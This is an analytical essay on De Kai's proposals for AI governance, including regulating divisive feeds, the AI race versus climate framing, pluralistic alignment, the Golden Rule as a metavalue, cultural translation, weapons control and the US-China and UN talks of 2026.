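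De Kai writes that the heads of big technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, "have actually begged for regulation". The LessWrong reviewer points out that he cites no source and supports the claim with an aside about Detroit carmakers, whose industry works quite differently.

The claim is half right about Zuckerberg. In a March 2019 Washington Post article, he asked governments for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. *Above the Law* (Socrates, 2025), a blog post very critical of the industry, also names him among the leaders who have publicly called for AI regulation, along with Tim Cook of Apple, Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI. But in an open letter that the reviewer cites, he later asked for European rules that would have served Meta's own interests.

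Bezos is a poor example, and De Kai would have done better to name Altman or Pichai. Bezos said in 2019 that it made sense to regulate facial recognition and that Amazon's policy staff were working on proposals, but that was only one technology, and Amazon was selling it. The reviewer cites Bezos's more recent offer to help the Trump administration cut federal rules.

A company's request for regulation may be tactical even when it sounds sincere. Amba Kak, a former adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission, argues in AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* that public fear of AI has made it untenable for technology chiefs to oppose all regulation. Their next best move, she says, is "to place yourself in the driver's seat". A company's general call for rules is therefore weak evidence of what it wants, much weaker than its position on a particular bill.

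### Slowing some systems and speeding up others

Chapter 13 gives regulators little specific advice beyond the filtering criteria and the call to make them public. De Kai was somewhat more concrete in a December 2023 New York Times essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *Should A.I. accelerate?*. OpenAI had nearly collapsed the month before in a dispute among its leaders, and commentators were arguing over whether AI should speed up or slow down. De Kai replied that it depends on the AI. He argued that companies should slow the deployment of systems that worsen social and political instability, such as algorithms that "line up one conspiracy theory post after the other", and speed up work on systems that calm social and political conflicts and on ways for AI to handle goals that people disagree about.

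This is a sensible improvement on a single speed for everything, but a regulator would need to tell the two kinds apart by their measured effects, because technique and purpose don't distinguish them. De Kai says that the methods he helped develop for translation also drive polarising feeds, and no company sets out to build a system that inflames division. To measure the effects, a platform could show a new ranking to a random group of users, keep the old one for another group, and survey both on their hostility towards political opponents.

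Such trials are possible, but they need many participants because the effects are small. Stray and colleagues found an average effect of 0.027 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a simple trial needs about 21,500 people in each group (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.027²). Researchers can use fewer people if they also measure attitudes beforehand. A large platform has enough users, but it would have to persuade them to answer surveys.

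A test of hostility could also give the wrong result. X's algorithm would have passed, even though Gauthier and colleagues found that it moved some users' political opinions to the right. A feed that accurately reported corruption in a party might well fail because it made people dislike that party more, but a regulator should not slow it down for that.

De Kai's example of a system to accelerate is one of his own research projects, an AI that checks information and rephrases it to reduce readers' implicit biases. It might calm people, but it would also keep some wording from them. By his own standards, readers should be able to see the original and learn why the software changed it.

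Slowing deployment also suits new products better than the feeds that worry De Kai, which have been running for years and which their owners adjust constantly. A regulator who delayed every adjustment would keep the present ranking in place, however divisive it was. A better rule would require trials of existing feeds as well as of major changes, and a correction when hostility rises by more than a set amount. Choosing that amount would be difficult. A limit of 0.1 standard deviations would allow effects several times larger than the average that Stray and colleagues found, but enforcing a limit of 0.02 would require trials with about 39,000 people in each group.

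## Governing AI across countries and cultures

A regulator can order trials of a feed only within its own borders, but platforms and models operate across borders. De Kai wants countries to cooperate on AI, though he expects little from a single set of rules or of human goals. He has more faith in helping cultures understand one another, partly with AI.

### A race or a climate

De Kai told the South China Morning Post in 2025 that he would rather call AI a "climate change challenge" than a race between the United States and China, which is how politicians and technology executives often describe it. He meant that AI changes the social conditions in which everyone lives, whoever builds it. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also call the "AI race" a misnomer. AI developers have promoted talk of a race out of self-interest, according to Transformer's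 *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Just after Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war".

The climate comparison works well for the harms that worry De Kai most. People in one country use models and platforms built in another, and division builds up from billions of small choices, much as warming builds up from many sources of carbon. No country can simply opt out. China can block Facebook and YouTube in a way that no government could block carbon dioxide, but its citizens still use Chinese feeds that also run on AI.

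The comparison with carbon emissions works less well for what governments want, because carbon dioxide is an unwanted by-product, whereas governments and companies want powerful AI for its own sake. Suppose a country that races alone gains 3 points and its rival loses 3, that these effects cancel out if both race, and that each country that races also does 2 points of damage to both. If neither races, both score 0. If only one races, it scores +1 and its rival −5. If both race, each scores −4. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both score higher if neither races than if both do. If the damage is 4 points instead of 2, each does better by holding back.

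Governments therefore have a selfish reason to cooperate on dangers that would also hit the country that created them. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* similarly argues that a shared instinct for self-preservation may allow cooperation where formal regulation proves elusive. Governments have much less reason to cooperate over chips and computing power, where the investor Winston Ma, in CKGSB's *The digital race* (2026), sees a "compute arms race". Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, attributes much of the mistrust between the United States and China to their technology race. Renaming the rivalry would not remove these incentives.

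Climate diplomacy is also a discouraging model. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target, and the United States has still left it twice. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked much better, partly because manufacturers could develop substitutes and members restricted trade with countries outside it. Advanced AI has no substitute that would let a country give up the dangerous version cheaply.

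De Kai recognises that governments differ. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* in 2023, he described three "giant experiments". The United States, he said, was avoiding difficult questions. The European Union favoured governance, but its heavy bureaucracy would slow innovation, a blunt verdict given that he also mentioned The Future Society's help in drafting the EU AI Act. China, in his view, had followed the European model without slowing innovation and was taking companies' liability seriously. This view is too generous to China, whose 2023 rules for generative AI also require systems to uphold "core socialist values". That requirement lets officials decide which political ideas a chatbot may express, so it is hard to treat China's approach as just a faster version of European regulation.

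### Aligned to what?

De Kai's essay proposing to slow some AI systems and speed up others, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted, also contains his main objection to alignment. He asks which human objectives AI should follow, since people disagree about how to weigh liberty against the collective good, how to weigh free speech against safety from harmful speech, and how much inequality to allow. He writes that even OpenAI's few leaders could not agree on their goals, so aligning AI with all of humanity's goals looks hopeless.

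He partly blames researchers' habit of giving a system an objective function, a mathematical score for it to maximise, which tempts them to look for one that measures agreement with humanity. His example of a system with a clear goal is a medical AI that detected 99% of abnormal chest X-rays, more than human radiologists did. Even with this goal, someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for one more detection, because a system that flagged every X-ray would detect all the abnormal ones and be useless.

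A well-known voting paradox strengthens his objection. Suppose three groups of equal size rank liberty, equality and safety. The first ranks them in that order, the second ranks equality first, then safety, then liberty, and the third ranks safety first, then liberty, then equality. Two of the three groups prefer liberty to equality, two prefer equality to safety, and two prefer safety to liberty. These majority preferences form a cycle, so an engineer could not turn them into a single ranking for an AI to maximise, even knowing exactly what everyone wanted.

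This defeats the idea of one objective function for all of humanity, but much alignment research has a narrower aim. In the OpenAI programme that De Kai mentions, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led research into how people could get systems much smarter than themselves to follow human objectives at all. That problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the objectives. People who disagree still need a system that reliably follows its instructions, since one that ignores them all is no use to any side.

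The OpenAI example is also weaker evidence than it seems. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The dispute was at least as much about trust and who controlled the company as about what AI should be for. De Kai's other evidence suggests that people agree more than he acknowledges. In his account of the Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare, players from different cultures made only "slightly different" trade-offs.

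Alignment can also include a procedure for handling disagreement. The World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024) calls for explicit, auditable processes that turn values into rules and involve the people affected. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues describe three ways a model could respond to differing values. It could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a perspective the user chooses, or give answers in the same proportions as a particular population would.

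De Kai's own plan to train feeds on a bell curve of public preferences resembles the last of these. His filtering criteria are also an attempt at alignment, since they specify what a system should value when people want different things, so he is arguing against one version of alignment while proposing another. His question still matters because someone has to choose the procedure, and different procedures can produce different winners from the same opinions.

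### Metavalues and a hard case

Where cultures disagree about values, De Kai looks for principles about values that they might share, which he calls metavalues. *AI Pioneer De Kai Urges ‘Parenting’ Approach to Guide Artificial Intelligence Ethically* (Gaston, 2025), a second-hand summary of the South China Morning Post interview, reports that he wants developers to train AI on metavalues such as the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated. The rule crosses cultures, with versions in both the Gospel of Matthew and the *Analects* of Confucius.

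The Golden Rule is much less help with political speech, because people can apply it sincerely and reach opposite answers. Thai law punishes insulting the king with three to fifteen years in prison, whereas American law protects even crude mockery of a president. If a student in Bangkok asks a chatbot for a satirical poem about the king, a critic of the monarchy may think the chatbot should write it, because she would want the freedom to mock her own rulers, while a royalist may think it should refuse, because he would not want anyone to insult what he reveres.

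The rule could instead apply between countries, with each respecting the other's laws as it would want its own respected. The chatbot would then refuse to write the poem in Bangkok but write it in Boston. This gives a definite answer, but only by putting the Thai government's wishes ahead of the student's, which was the point in dispute.

Metavalues can still expose double standards. A government that jails its own critics while paying people to ridicule foreign leaders breaks the Golden Rule on any reading. The rule also supports telling the student that the chatbot refused because of the law, since few people would want that hidden from them. But a court, a legislature or a company would still have to decide whether the chatbot should provide the poem.

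Gaston reports that De Kai also wants AI to value diversity, inclusion and open-mindedness, and to adopt Enlightenment principles and a scientific mindset. These values are ordinary but contested. Gaston writes that De Kai acknowledges this, and mentions the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programmes and China's political censorship of AI training. There are good arguments for most of these values, but De Kai would have to persuade people of them, because the Golden Rule does not settle the disagreements.

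### Cultural translation

De Kai also proposes using AI to help people understand how another group frames an issue. He calls this cultural translation, and the idea grew out of his early work in Hong Kong. He told Strike Graph that the English-speaking minority and Chinese-speaking majority there could barely communicate, and that he had hoped translation software would reduce misunderstanding. His research has since moved from translating languages towards translating perspectives, and Speakers Connect writes that he recently founded an Empathetic AI Institute.

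In the preface to *Raising AI*, De Kai calls for empathy, by which he means a deliberate effort to see a situation as a member of another group sees it. He distinguishes this from pity and from the reflex of feeling sad when someone cries. The effort takes mental energy that people struggling to feed their families may not have, so he wants AI to make it easier, just as his phone's maps make it easier to find his way.

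De Kai told Strike Graph that once people think of a policy as a war, as with the "war on drugs", they want to win it and forget to ask what enemy could be defeated. A cultural translator could restate the policy in the words a doctor, a police officer or a drug user's family might use, and readers could then compare the versions.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes a working example in which Tang's team and the Napolitan Institute brought together more than 2,000 Americans, five from each congressional district. An AI model rephrased arguments about climate justice in biblical language, and religious arguments about caring for creation in the language of climate justice. More than 96% of participants agreed on fundamental values. That is encouraging, but the result would be more informative if compared with the share who agreed beforehand. People who agree that nature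 deserves care may also still disagree about a carbon tax.

Translation can also go wrong without any factual error. HKU Common Core's *Beyond Human vs Machine* (2025) describes research in which students in Hong Kong and Australia used chatbots to translate health information for speakers of minority languages. The results were often technically correct but culturally offensive, and some used derogatory terms for disabled children. A reader who knows only one of the two cultures can easily miss such a mistake, so these systems need reviewers from both. Tang also points out that the ability to adapt a message to someone else's context is just as useful to a scammer.

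De Kai illustrates his "translation mindset" with the parable of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man touches one part and mistakes it for the whole. The parable fits only disputes in which every side is partly right. If one side denies a documented massacre, a sympathetic translation could make the falsehood more persuasive, so the system would first need the kind of evidence test De Kai proposes for feeds.

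In a passage quoted by Creative Good (2026), Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical warns against the idea that one language, "even a digital one", could translate everything about a person into data and performance. The headline of De Kai's June 2026 newsletter, listed by Reletter, presents his translation mindset as a way to resist what the Pope calls the "Babel syndrome". That could work if people can choose among several translators and check them against the original words. If most people relied on one company's model, they would all see other cultures through the same digital language.

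### Weapons and the limits of control

De Kai most fears that AI will make people hate one another while making it easier for them to kill. In 2019 he said in the South China Morning Post's *People need to wake up to dangers of AI* that it was "wishful thinking" to hope to control technology as governments control uranium. He said the priority was therefore "to alter human culture". The 2025 preface repeats the concern, describing fleets of lethal drones built from commodity parts as the present danger and bioweapons as the coming one.

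One source he cites for the biological threat does not support it well. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with a chatbot's help and plans made with the internet alone. But the study tested much weaker models than those of 2026, so it offers little reassurance about current models.

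Uranium is relatively easy to control because it is radioactive and because enriching it to weapons grade takes specialised plants. A trained model is a computer file that people can copy, and drone parts have many ordinary uses, so De Kai is right that neither will be as easy to contain. But training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, and so much electricity that the training is hard to hide. Governments have a much better chance of controlling that stage than of recalling a model after its release.

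His argument for putting culture first also has a mathematical problem. He asked The Innovator how likely it was that nobody would use such weapons out of fear if everyone had access to them. If N people have access and each has an independent probability p of using a weapon in a given year, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a million people and a one-in-a-million probability each, that chance is 63%. It falls to 39% if a change in culture halves everyone's probability, and to 1% if controls instead cut access to 10,000 people.

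These inputs are invented, and a hundredfold fall in hostility would work as well as a hundredfold cut in access. But the people most likely to attack are the hardest to reach with appeals for empathy, so De Kai's fear of the lone attacker is a stronger argument for restricting access than for changing culture.

Treaties can help even when the ingredients are common. Many of the chemicals used to make chemical weapons have civilian uses, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023. It also requires them to outlaw the banned activities for private individuals. It did not prevent chemical attacks in Syria, so cultural change and intelligence work still matter. Pope Francis called for a binding global treaty on AI in January 2024, according to Fudan University. De Kai's case for cultural change is compatible with such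 a treaty, and he told The Innovator he wanted to de-escalate the arms race and "foster collaborative governance".

### The UN and the US-China talks in 2026

The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI governance in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and other groups. Its first two meetings are set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. De Kai's climate comparison fits the panel well, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave governments a shared account of the science, which helped them negotiate but did not make them cut emissions. The UN's AI bodies cover only non-military uses, so their work excludes the weapons that De Kai fears.

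The United States and China have dealt with military questions directly. Sullivan writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University, reports in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

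Negotiators who wanted to build on the 2024 statement would need to define human control. The term could mean that leaders decide without advice from AI, or only that a person approves what an AI system recommends. A person with only a few minutes to decide might do little more than confirm the recommendation.

Cultural translation might help here by showing each delegation what the other means by "human control". De Kai described a similar approach in 2023, when he told The Innovator that his university and Tsinghua would hold a summit that December for academics, think tanks and people who advise politicians, to get around "political grandstanding". But each government would also need inspections, shared records or technical checks to know whether the other was keeping its promise, and De Kai's proposals include none of these. He appears not to have commented publicly on the 2026 talks,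 and his main statements on global governance predate both UN bodies.
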